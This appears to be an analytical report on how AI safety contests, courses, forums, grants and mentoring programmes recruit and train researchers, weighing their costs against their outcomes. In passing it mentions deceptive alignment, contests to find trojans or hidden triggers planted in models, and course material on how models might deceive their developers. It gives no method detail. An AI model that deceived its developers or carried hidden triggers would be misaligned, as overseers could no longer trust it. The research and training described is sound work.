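In March 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) started a contest for arguments that might change its views about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions. Six won a total of $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. That is $1,667 per submission, slightly more than the ELK contest paid, but only about 4% of submissions won anything, compared with 28% for ELK.

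This difference matters to people with little savings. Suppose someone has $10,000 and an average chance of winning, and losing half her money would hurt her as much as doubling it would please her. An ELK entry is worth about $1,100 to her and a Worldviews entry only about $700, although the Worldviews contest pays more on average. If each entry takes 25 hours that she could spend earning $30 an hour, only the ELK entry is worth her time. A sponsor can therefore attract more amateurs with the same money by offering more, smaller prizes.

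The Worldviews contest seems to have avoided the problem of entrants writing what they think a funder wants to hear. Most of the winning titles suggest that the danger from AI is smaller or further away than many people in AI safety believe. David Wheaton, for example, argued that deceptive alignment (a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training) is less than 1% likely by default. According to Schukraft, the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected. He also said a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

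Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 tournament in which participants had debated and forecast risks to humanity's survival. It called the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI. The tournament had ended five months before the contest began. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research. The $75,000 was therefore a recognition prize that can't have prompted the work, and it went to an organisation with plenty of other funding.

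Some of the contest's winners also had connections in the field. Michael Cohen, who won $25,000 for arguing that training AI to imitate people is probably safe, later updated his paper with Marcus Hutter, a joint winner of the AI Alignment Prize's second round. Open Philanthropy wanted good arguments from anyone, so this was no reason to refuse Cohen a prize, but a donor who wants new researchers shouldn't count all 135 submissions as recruits. Schukraft didn't claim in the announcement that the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's estimates or led to any new careers.

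### Who should judge

The AI Alignment Awards offered large prizes for work on two open problems, corrigibility and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do the wrong thing in new situations. The organisers chose four judges who had worked on these subjects, including Soares, and this choice started an argument about how such contests look to machine-learning researchers outside AI safety.

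One commenter liked the contest but thought the panel would seem very strange to these researchers. In a quick look at the four judges' publications, the commenter counted one first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference. The judge with the most recognisable credentials was a doctoral student early in his studies. The commenter feared an outsider would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior machine-learning researcher willing to take its ideas seriously.

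A second commenter, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, thought that large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would together look "pretty fishy". Even if the judges were fair and the entries good, the damage to the field's reputation could cancel much of the benefit.

The organisers replied that they wanted more people to think about the central problems of alignment, and that established researchers were not their main audience. They had picked judges from the few people who had already thought about those problems in depth. One judge had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and another had led an early and influential paper on corrigibility. Several machine-learning researchers had commented on the plans before the launch, and none had called the contest extremely weird. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a more varied panel would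 be better, other things being equal, but said that many of the core problems were not yet defined precisely enough to score solutions.

This didn't convince the first commenter, who guessed that more than 60% of the people in their laboratory would react badly to the panel. Those colleagues might infer that concern about alignment came mostly from people who didn't understand machine learning, some of them rich, or that the field looked down on peer review.

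The organisers were probably right about scoring, since much of the work on corrigibility is defining it. But this doesn't explain the narrow panel, because an established machine-learning researcher can also make subjective judgments and could have served alongside the specialists. The organisers did ask for suggestions, and the first commenter thought the panel would be relatively easy to change. Finding senior people who know the subject and are willing to read dozens of entries would still take time.

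The critics had no evidence that the panel put anyone off, and the organisers had only the reactions of the few people they consulted. The organisers could have tested this with a small experiment, showing a random half of a few hundred machine-learning researchers the original list of judges and the other half a list with two well-known professors added, then asking both groups whether they would enter or recommend the contest. The answers would also have shown whether these researchers cared more about the judges or the amount of money.

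The ELK contest offers a partial remedy for the disagreement about criteria. Nobody could define a complete solution to the puzzle in a way a machine could check, but the Center could list the objections a new proposal had to overcome. Entrants knew roughly what to aim for, and the judges had to give a specific reason for rejecting an idea. This only works if someone has already spent months collecting objections to the problem's proposed solutions, and the Center still had to make many debatable decisions.

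### Contests with results that judges can test

The Inverse Scaling Prize asked entrants for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants could understand this goal without accepting any particular theory of AI risk. Judges could check a submission by running it on models of different sizes, though they still had to decide which failures were important. According to the organiser who criticised the AI Alignment Awards, the prize also had a larger and more varied panel and used outside reviewers.

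The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) went further in adapting its contests to mainstream machine learning. In 2022 it held a competition at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, to detect "trojans", hidden functions planted in a neural network. The same year it gave three best-paper awards at a computer-vision conference for work on models' resistance to unfamiliar kinds of attack. Researchers could take part in these at their usual venues and in their usual style of writing.

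CAIS's SafeBench competition then offered $250,000 for new benchmarks that assess or reduce risks from AI, in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Its judges included the machine-learning professors Zico Kolter and Bo Li, so the objection about a small circle applied less to it. The organisers were impressed by the number and quality of submissions and said all four categories were well represented. Robustness, already an established subject, was the most popular.

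| Contest | What entrants sent | Prize money | How to win | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | Training methods | $274,000 paid | Survive every published counterexample | Help people start contributing, and find staff |
| ALTER | Mathematical results | $50,000 offered | Score highest, with at least 12 points out of 16 | Find staff |
| AI Worldviews | Arguments | $225,000 paid | Persuade judges that the argument is useful | Challenge the funder's views |
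| SafeBench | Benchmarks | $250,000 offered | Impress a panel of researchers | Produce new tests for AI systems |

Other people can use a benchmark even if its authors never work on AI safety again. But building a good one usually takes a team, computing power and months of work, which university laboratories can provide more easily than amateurs working in their spare time. SafeBench's format was therefore better suited to drawing established researchers towards safety than to bringing in unaffiliated people. A sponsor could make it easier for amateurs to take part by also paying for small contributions, such as finding wrong answers in an existing benchmark.

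Finding a trojan is more accessible, because the organisers can supply the model and keep the answer secret. More recently, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for a puzzle about a model with a hidden trigger. The organisers can test a claimed trigger without knowing the entrant's qualifications or sharing their views on alignment. However, people who are good at finding a planted trigger may not be as good at detecting deception that nobody planted.

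The organisers of the ELK contest ran short of time even though it closed nine months before the release of ChatGPT. In a new contest with the same rules, one person could use a model to write 50 plausible proposals in an afternoon. The organisers could use another model to test them against the published counterexamples, but a specialist would still have to look for a new counterexample to any proposal that passed. In a contest to find a hidden trigger, the organisers can check 50 wrong guesses in a few seconds of computing time. If an entrant's AI finds the trigger, the sponsor still learns that it can be found, but learns much less about whether the entrant is worth hiring.

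## Courses, reading groups and forum feedback in AI safety

People could enter the ELK contest only if they understood the puzzle or could learn it from a long technical report. Most people who become interested in AI risk are less prepared. They can study alone, join a reading group, take a course, or post an idea on a forum for feedback. These routes are usually free, and they reach far more people than the contests did.

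### From reading lists to courses

Early newcomers to alignment mostly taught themselves. Nate Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* set out what they should study to follow the institute's mathematical work. MIRI also helped outside groups with basic expenses, under the name MIRIx. Scott Garrabrant, who later won first prize in the AI Alignment Prize, and a few others had wanted to hold their own workshops in MIRI's style, and MIRI asked them to choose a name that didn't suggest it was in charge. MIRIx imitates the name TEDx, which is used for independently organised TED events.

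MIRI suggested that a MIRIx workshop could be as informal as gathering some friends to read MIRI's papers, scribble on whiteboards and go out to dinner. Groups could also spend several days on one research problem, and MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to give tutorials at the first meeting. One workshop, which the Future of Humanity Institute held with MIRI, included experienced researchers such as Paul Christiano and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. MIRI had discontinued the programme by 2024, but other local groups still meet. The online directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists a monthly study group in Tokyo and reading clubs in Buenos Aires, among others.

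BlueDot Impact, the main successor to these informal groups, began at Cambridge in 2021. BlueDot says its founders wanted to work on AI safety but didn't know where to start, because the important arguments were scattered across the internet and they had few people to talk to. They started reading groups, which grew into a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals, with a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. BlueDot's courses are free, and its *About us* page now reports more than 10,000 people trained, a staff of 20 and $71 million raised.

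CAIS offers an online course in machine-learning safety. Its Intro to ML Safety programme is for people who want to take the course with others, and gives participants a discussion group, mentorship and a small stipend. CAIS has a separate textbook and course for people without a technical background.

### What participants do each week

Mitchell Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, recorded the topics and reading times for an early BlueDot course on alignment.

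| Week | Topic | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | 95 minutes |
| 2 | Rewards that miss what designers want, and why different goals can lead to similar behaviour | 80 minutes |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | 95 minutes |
| 4 | Supervising AI by splitting hard tasks into smaller ones | 110 minutes |
| 5 | Supervising AI with adversarial techniques | 90 minutes |
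| 6 | Interpretability | 100 minutes |
| 7 | Governance, or the mathematical theory of agents | 80 or 100 minutes |

The reading takes about 11 hours, less than most people would need for one textbook. It gives newcomers an overview of the field and enough vocabulary to follow a research paper, but very little practice.

BlueDot Impact says each of its current courses takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most people start with a course on AI strategy and then specialise. *Technical AI Safety*, a participant's outline of the 2025 course of that name, describes a six-week course, which at those hours would take about four to seven hours a week. The participant studied how to filter training data, train models to behave more safely and design tests for a model's worst behaviour, as well as how models might deceive their developers.

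In a typical week, participants read and do exercises on their own, then meet their group for activities with a facilitator. Many then do a project. BlueDot Impact offers small grants for a "project sprint" linked to the technical course, and its *Sitemap* (2026) lists some of the write-ups. One project applied probes, which are simple tools for reading a model's internal activity, to Indonesian. Another reproduced a study of how readily language models try to persuade people on harmful topics. Both suit beginners because the method already exists and participants can compare their results with earlier ones.

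In 2022 BlueDot's organisers had trouble finding facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking for volunteers or recommendations. They now recruit teaching fellows who each lead five to ten groups and work at least half-time. People can lead a discussion well without being able to supervise research, so hiring teaching fellows lets a course grow without taking much time from the field's few senior researchers.

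Selecting participants also takes less time than judging a contest. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, two people spent two weeks on 450 applications, or about 21 minutes on each. Grunewald's guess for judging the 2022 philanthropy prize was 84 minutes per entry. BlueDot has since automated most of its selection work.

### Who finishes

BlueDot now records who does the reading and who attends each session, neither of which it knew in 2022. Adam Jones (2024) reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, compared with 71% and 36% in the previous round, which began in March. BlueDot rated 56% of submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42%. About 28% of the June participants therefore produced a high-quality project, compared with 15% in March.

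These completion rates are high compared with those of the contests in San Diego and Mexico, but the people and the task are different. BlueDot chooses its participants, and a course project doesn't have to beat anyone else's. BlueDot also breaks up groups with low attendance and moves the remaining members so that they are with other engaged participants. That probably helps the people who stay, but it makes it harder to tell whether good groups cause high attendance or result from it.

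Dennis Zhang, Gad Allon and Jan Van Mieghem ran three experiments in an online course with more than 30,000 students for *Does Social Interaction Improve Learning Outcomes?* (2017). In one, they encouraged randomly selected students to hold live discussions in pairs. Students who did so raised their quiz completion and scores by about 10% in the following week. This supports using small groups, though quiz results over a single week are easy to improve.

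The evidence on planning and deadlines is mixed. René Kizilcec and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tested short exercises on about 250,000 students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Exercises that asked students to plan their studying made them more active in the first few weeks but didn't raise the proportion who finished. Richard Patterson (2018), in *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?*, tested a stronger commitment, letting students limit their time on distracting websites in advance. These students were 40% more likely to finish than the control group. Alerts about wasted time had no detectable effect. A weekly meeting with people who expect you to have done the reading seems closer to Patterson's commitment than to a written plan, but neither experiment tested such meetings.

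Coaching is the nearest comparison for facilitators. In *The Effects of Student Coaching* (2014), Eric Bettinger and Rachel Baker studied about 13,500 American college students. A lottery assigned some of them to a coach who called them regularly, and a year later those students were about five percentage points more likely to be enrolled than the others. A facilitator who meets six or eight people at once might help each of them less, but at a much lower cost.

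None of these experiments measured participants' research. Someone can attend every session and finish a project but do no further work on alignment, and a participant with a good idea may leave in the third week to pursue it. Trying too hard to raise completion rates could even make a course worse for research, if the provider sets easier projects or persuades people to stay when they have something better to do.

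### Why a high success rate can mean very little

Providers prefer to advertise the jobs their graduates get, but these figures can hide how much a course helped. Suppose two courses have 300 participants each. Course A admits 200 people who have already decided to look for work in AI safety and 100 who are only curious. Course B admits only people who have already decided. Without any course, 35% of the decided and 5% of the curious would be working in the field two years later. Course A raises these figures to 40% and 15%, while Course B has no effect. Two years later, 95 of Course A's participants and 105 of Course B's would be working in the field.

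| | Course A | Course B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have worked in the field anyway | 75 | 105 |
| Work in the field after the course | 95 | 105 |
| Advertised success rate | 32% | 35% |
| Extra people in the field | 20 | 0 |

Course B has the better success rate, although it achieved nothing. A provider can also raise its rate by turning away the curious applicants, whom Course A helped most.

BlueDot's figures for its 2022 alignment course raise this problem, which its staff partly addressed. They offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants, at a cost of about £440 each, and estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. They later searched for everyone online, sent a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 who worked on AI safety roughly full-time, or 36% (BlueDot gives 37%). Of the 105 among them who were new to the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted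 to work in it, and the other 20 had planned a different career or none.

The course cost about £150,000, or £1,430 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20. BlueDot's staff believe that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, though their conclusion omits the word "most". If the true number is ten, the cost was £15,000 each. Even that would be cheap for a full-time researcher, if these people are doing useful research. But the 123 include everyone whose work seemed to be motivated by AI safety, and the figures don't show how many do research or how good it is.

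The course might also have benefited the 85, who said in the survey that it had helped them find suitable roles sooner. If each started three months earlier, the course added about 21 years of work, at a cost of roughly £7,000 per year of work. But the estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* imply that the field added about 700 full-time positions between 2022 and 2025, so many determined people would probably have found jobs without BlueDot's help. Applicants who want a place also have a reason to sound determined, so some of the 85 may have been less certain than they claimed. If so, the course changed more minds than the count of 20 suggests.

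The 108 applicants who received no offer would make a useful comparison, and BlueDot could look them up online in the same way. If 20% of them now worked on AI safety, compared with 36% of the people with offers, the course could hardly have caused more than the 16-point difference. It would probably have caused less, because BlueDot presumably rejected the weaker applicants. Comparing people just above and just below the cut-off would remove some of this bias, but the sample would be small.

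Assigning starting dates by lottery would be better. BlueDot now claims that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. It could accept a large group of suitable applicants, let a random half start at once, ask the rest to wait for a later course, and compare the two groups six months after the first had finished. If the true figures were 25% for the first group and 20% for the second, BlueDot would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No prize for alignment research has attracted that many entrants, but BlueDot could probably recruit them, since it has trained more than 10,000 people.

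The 25% figure would put 2,500 of the 10,000 people BlueDot Impact has trained in "impactful roles". But BlueDot estimates, in its introduction to an October 2026 interview with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, that only two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. BlueDot can't have supplied nearly all of them, since many came through doctoral programmes, AI companies or MATS. Either "impactful roles" must include other work, such as jobs in biosecurity, or the 25% must apply to only some of the people BlueDot has trained. BlueDot also gives grants to people who want to change careers, so the figure may partly reflect that funding and not just the course.

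It is also uncertain whether advertising a course brings in people who would be good at the work. Jones tried to answer this for the March 2024 round in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, but he concedes that BlueDot hadn't collected good data and that paid advertisements had brought in too few people to analyse.

### How a newcomer's post gets read

A course gives newcomers someone to talk to for a few weeks. They can also get comments from specialists on a forum, if the specialists read their posts. A LessWrong staff member reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the site publishes what it rejects, usually with a reason, so that anyone can check whether the moderators are being fair.

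According to *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), the moderators used to approve almost anything that was earnest or reasonably well written, then vote it down if they thought it was bad. As they prepared for many more newcomers, they concluded that the right standard depends on how many people arrive. The same post might therefore have been approved in 2021 and rejected in 2026, because the moderators had less time for each newcomer.

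Moderators now tell newcomers to treat a first post like a job application. They want a new and interesting point, new evidence or an advance on earlier discussion, and they advise writers to start by explaining the main point in about three sentences. If a post on AI seems too basic, moderators may send the writer a link to introductory reading and an invitation to ask questions in an open thread. This is quick, but a writer who wanted to know what was wrong with an argument may learn very little.

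Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. An outsider normally posts on LessWrong first and hopes that someone will promote the post to the Alignment Forum. Most amateurs therefore need approval from LessWrong's moderators before specialists see their work. Approval doesn't guarantee comments, because reading a long technical post by a stranger takes a lot of effort.

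A newcomer rejected by a forum complained in *Issue with AI alignment* that they had posted only to get feedback, which a personal blog would not have provided. The writer argued that forums lose diverse views by turning outsiders away, and wondered how many others had had the same experience. A single complaint can't show that the moderators reject good ideas, but an amateur with no colleagues loses more from a rejection than a doctoral student, who can show the draft to a supervisor.

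### AI-written submissions

Chatbots made this filtering much harder. In 2025 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that many newcomers to the site believed they had discovered an emerging consciousness while talking to a language model. They had written posts about it, apparently with the model's help. Raemon first estimated that there were 10 to 20 such newcomers a day, but a colleague who counted them estimated about eight a day, up from fewer than one. A reader then asked several chatbots where to publish this kind of material, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

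Raemon said the moderators usually had about 30 new users to process each morning, and his impression was that they rejected more than half as AI-generated. Processing 30 users would take two and a half hours at five minutes each, or 15 hours at the half hour that curl's security team spent on each bug report.

Eight months later the submissions were harder to judge. Writers now said they had spent months running interpretability experiments with ChatGPT. The posts used plausible technical terms but usually didn't explain why the experiment was interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether a few of them were genuine. Many of the writers introduced themselves just as an honest amateur would, saying that they weren't experts in machine learning, had a degree in something else and had made a good-faith effort to check the work.

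LessWrong responded by tightening its rules. Under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, which dates from 2025, established users could use AI as an assistant if they edited the result properly. A later note bars first-time writers from including any AI text. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* describes the stricter 2026 rules for everyone else:

- Text that a model wrote or heavily edited must go in a marked block with the model's name.
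- Light editing by a model is acceptable, and so are facts and arguments that the writer found with its help, provided the words are the writer's own.
- Software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold for AI-written text outside those blocks. This had applied to newcomers, and the moderators extended it to established users and planned to lower the threshold.
- People who aren't fluent in English can write in their own language and ask a model for a direct translation.

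The moderators mainly argue that readers should be able to treat a post as its author's testimony. If someone asks why the author is so confident about a claim, "I didn't write that sentence" is a poor answer. One commenter under the announcement gave an example of the problem without meaning to. They first objected that they were two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts that they dictated and a model tidied up. They later said that the transcripts were basically useless to other readers and that they were rewriting nearly every sentence by hand.

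The rules also depend on reputation. Neel Nanda, an established interpretability researcher, said that he had substantial help from a model with several of his popular posts. The moderators reviewed the posts and said they were fine. That is a sensible use of their time, since they know his work, but a stranger who writes the same way has no track record to point to.

Automatic detection will also make mistakes. Suppose newcomers submit 30 posts a day, 20 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others removes 18 of the 20, which saves the moderators most of their work. It also rejects one human writer every two days, or about 180 a year. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but also rejects more human writers. Newcomers can appeal, but some will leave instead.

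SocArXiv, which distributes social-science papers before peer review, went further and stopped accepting most papers about AI for three months from November 2025. Its director, Philip Cohen (2026), explained that the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, give them time to write a policy and encourage authors to publish elsewhere. LessWrong could hardly do the same, since AI is one of its main subjects.

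Some of the people behind these posts might do useful work with better advice. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, eggsyntax (2025) suggests that they first show the idea to a different model, with no memory of earlier conversations and no hint that the idea is theirs, then write down a prediction that could prove wrong, test it, and ask people to comment on the shortest possible account of the idea. A commenter objected that plenty of good science involves no experiment, and thought it more important for outsiders to know the current state of a field and make their work useful to the people in it. For conceptual alignment research, the commenter's standard is better because many ideas can't yet be tested, though meeting it takes a lot of reading.

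A reader of Raemon's posts suggested a separate channel with lower standards for students. Students' early posts are often weak, but students learn from the comments, whereas comments on an AI-written post may teach no one. It is hard to know who is a student, but a course provider could help by vouching for people whose projects its staff have followed for several weeks. This would be better evidence than the style of a first post.

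### Reading first or starting first

The case for reading lists is strongest for people without contacts in the field. A programmer in a town with no other interested people can't ask a researcher what to read, as a doctoral student near a research group can. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course* promised these people structure, accountability and a conceptual map of the field. A shared list also spares specialists from answering the same questions repeatedly. If each of the 342 people in BlueDot's 2022 course had asked a researcher for an hour's introduction, those conversations would have taken about two months of full-time work.

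Reading also helps people avoid ideas that others have already tried. An ELK entrant who knew which strategies the judges had already considered could have started with a different one.

But shared reading can lead people to the same ideas. MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* opens by reminding readers that dozens or hundreds of people like them are in a similar position and will probably make the same choices. A hundred people who learn the field from one syllabus are likely to notice the same gaps and propose the same solutions. They may also learn which questions are considered respectable before they form their own. People from other fields were the most likely to solve companies' unsolved technical problems, and an outsider who first learns to think like a specialist may lose some of that advantage.

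Reading lists also go out of date. According to a June 2022 note in Soares's guide, the guide had changed only lightly since 2015, and MIRI was by then hiring less. Someone who followed it could have spent a year preparing for a job that was no longer likely to exist. BlueDot changes its courses far more often, but this means last year's graduates may have missed material that this year's consider basic.

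A single course causes less delay than critics of reading lists suggest. At five hours a week, 25 to 40 hours of study takes five to eight weeks, and an introductory course followed by a specialised one takes 10 to 16. The risk is that preparation becomes a career stage with no obvious end. ML4Good (2026), which runs nine-day training camps for groups of about 20, suggests taking a BlueDot or university course first, and a camp may then lead to an application for a mentored programme. Someone with a full-time job could spend a year of evenings and holidays qualifying for the next stage without attempting a research problem.

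BlueDot advises newcomers to start from a problem they want to solve. An amateur could choose one in the first week, write down a rough answer before reading anyone else's, and then use the reading list to find out what is wrong with it. This takes only a few hours and leaves a record of what the person thought before the course influenced their views.

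## Grants, mentoring and part-time projects for people already interested

A newcomer who has finished a course and tried a research problem usually needs time to continue and a mentor who can see where the attempt goes wrong. Grants pay for the time, while mentored programmes provide the mentor and sometimes a stipend. Both cost much more per person than a reading group, so a donor has more reason to ask whether the recipients would have carried on without help.

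### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which hosted it. The grants totalled just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. The fund relied mainly on part-time managers, who assessed applications alongside their main work in research, policy or running organisations.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used the fund's public database to estimate that such grants cost about $80,000 per year of work for a researcher and about $53,000 for someone still learning the skills. At the lower rate, funding one day a week would cost about $10,600 a year. That could suit an amateur with a job better than a full-time grant, because they would keep most of their salary and have a whole working day for research instead of scattered evenings.

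The old fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time and doesn't require an introduction. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000, so the day a week would just qualify. But the fund started with only about $1 million, enough for 24 grants of the old average size. Its managers also mainly want to help people start organisations, because they think the field already has plenty of schemes for training individuals.

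Lightcone Commons, a new platform for distributing donations, also accepts applications from individuals. Its organizers expect to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who like the same project share its cost.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the LTFF's lead manager lists small grants to individuals among the legally complex grants that took a disproportionate amount of time. If checking a recipient costs $2,000 whatever the size of the grant, it adds 20% to the cost of a $10,000 grant but only 0.4% to that of a $500,000 one. A large fund that refuses small requests may simply be avoiding this overhead.

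EA Funds also argues for quick decisions, because an applicant who can't get money in time may start a doctorate or take a secure job. A fast grant then makes a large difference, because it arrives when the person would otherwise leave. This argument applies less to amateurs, who already have secure jobs and can usually wait.

### Part-time projects with a mentor

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a more experienced person to guide the research, and each team writes up its findings. One camp had 130 participants on 26 projects, according to a funding appeal from the organisers, who were running out of personal savings. Arb Research put the proposed budget at $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 people, or $600 to $3,000 each.

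The larger Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs people with mentors for three months of part-time, remote work. In autumn 2025 it had 309 participants from 55 countries working on 80 projects. Its parent organisation, Kairos, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says many more of the applications are now weak, although the number of strong ones has also risen.

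Mentors choose their own participants, so an applicant's chances depend heavily on the project. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project in autumn 2025 attracted 249 applications and the least popular attracted five. People who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting a place, compared with 33% for those who applied to six to ten. Keener or better-prepared people may apply to more projects, which would explain some of the difference. Still, someone with no reputation would do well to apply to less famous mentors too.

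SPAR asks mentors for two to ten hours a week. With about four participants per project, each participant gets between 7 and 34 hours of a mentor's time over three months. Even the lower figure is more attention from a specialist than most contest entrants get. The cost of a place is hard to estimate because the $50 million that Kairos has raised for two years also covers university groups, workshops and several new programmes.

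### Weekend events that lead to longer projects

Apart Research begins with a weekend hackathon, where people form teams and write a short research report. It invites the most promising teams into its Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a proposal. It then invites the most promising of these into a four-to-six-month fellowship that aims to produce a published paper. An engineer can try AI safety research this way without leaving their job, and Apart Research sees some of their work before it spends much money.

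By November 2025, its 45 hackathons had attracted more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 reports. It had supported 105 fellows, who produced 22 peer-reviewed publications, and it counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. It estimates that a hackathon for over 300 people costs about $12,500, a Studio place $1,000 and a fellowship $5,000, plus free computing from partners. At those prices, everything it had run by then would have cost about $1.1 million, or $38,000 per placement. The true cost per placement could be lower, because it had kept poor records of people who attended in person at local sites.

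Local organisers can run such events for even less, partly because they don't pay themselves. AI Safety Colombia's *Running the Bogota hub* lists costs of about $3,430, or $104 per participant and $310 per finished report. This excludes the organisers' time, as well as the judging and prizes, which Apart Research covered. AI Safety México spent about $35 per person on a three-day event with free venues.

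Apart Research's best example of a career change is Philip Quirke, an IT professional who had no experience of AI when he joined. He went on to write five papers, win $90,000 in grants and become a research lead. Most participants stop after the weekend. Apart Research considers this a strength, because it wants to concentrate support on the best teams. But some amateurs will need more than 48 hours to show what they can do, especially if their idea is conceptual and they can't build a demonstration of it.

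### Full-time mentoring

MATS, the most expensive of these programmes, had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. Fellows spend 12 weeks on a research project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and research managers help with everyday problems. MATS says that about 75% of fellows continue for another six to twelve months with full funding.

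Kidd put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800 when he was raising money for the 2026 programmes. The cost has probably risen, since MATS now offers a $19,200 stipend and a $24,000 computing budget, which together exceed that figure if fellows spend the whole budget. MATS also provides housing, food and travel.

About 2,210 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and roughly one in 18 got an offer. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts* describes the selection. A language model screened out clearly weak applications, and further automated grading chose about 600 people for mentors to consider. On the main track, research skills counted for half of the score, but that half was multiplied by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field. An applicant who earned 80 out of 100 on everything would therefore score 80 with experience in a closely related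 field, but 64 with experience in a distant one. The rule may predict who will do well in 12 weeks, but it works against people who bring unfamiliar methods.

Applicants also give up time, about 6,600 hours in total if each spent three hours on the first stage. That is more than the rough estimate of 4,900 hours for all entries to the ELK contest. Rejected applicants usually have less to show for their time than losing entrants, who at least have research they can publish.

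### Later careers and the missing comparison

MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 participants now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in at least one of its programmes. Like the figures for BlueDot's graduates, these don't show how many people would have found such work anyway.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, by an evaluation specialist new to the field, audits 17 programmes, including all those above. None had published results with a comparison group, though each scores its applicants and could follow up those it narrowly rejected. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome.

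The audit also includes a question about additionality that alumni can't answer. Suppose a graduate wouldn't have got her job at a research organisation without the programme. If the organisation would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has helped her but hasn't added a researcher. To find out, someone would have to ask employers about the runners-up.

Kidd replied in the discussion that MATS mainly aims to speed up careers. He also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out detailed but unpublished investigations of MATS. He suspected that AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less incentive to commission one. That explains the difference, but donors who can't see the investigations still have little evidence for judging MATS.

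The best outside evidence is an assessment by Arb Research, which AI Safety Camp commissioned. Arb Research looked up 101 people from three earlier camps and found 21 who had no publications on AI before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project or follow-on work from it. Excluding those who already had research experience in a related field left eight people (7.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15%) whose careers had plausibly changed course. Arb Research's final estimate was 5–10%, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher.

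This is more careful than an ordinary success rate, but Arb Research had to judge from each person's history what would have happened without the camp. It acknowledged that participants were already interested in AI safety, so even the eight might have found another way in. It also couldn't assess the quality of their research. Because it looked for publications, it could have missed people who contributed usefully on forums or helped with other people's projects.

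### What alumni say helped them

Arb Research also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of them, about 10%, replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Those four are 17% of the people who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else.

In 2024, MATS asked its alumni whether their publications would have happened without the programme. In a summary that Kidd quoted, 78% of respondents said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have. Because the summary combines the two answers, it doesn't show how many chose "probably". 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

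In a later survey, MATS asked 123 alumni how it had helped them. The most common answers were greater research or technical skill (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The last three received 75 mentions in total, so much of the programme's value to fellows may be that it helps them convince employers. That benefits the field only if employers would otherwise have overlooked these fellows.

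People who reply to these surveys tend to be the successful ones. In the later survey, about 95% of 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, whereas MATS's figure for all its earlier alumni is 75%. The two figures may use different definitions, but one would expect a gap in this direction if people who had left the field ignored the email. Memory adds another bias, because someone who now works in alignment may remember the programme as a turning point in light of the career that followed.

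In all three surveys, people answered questions about a programme they had attended, and none of the published answers mentions prizes. The surveys can't show whether a prize first interested any of these people in the subject, and they leave out prizewinners who never joined a programme.

### What one continuing researcher costs

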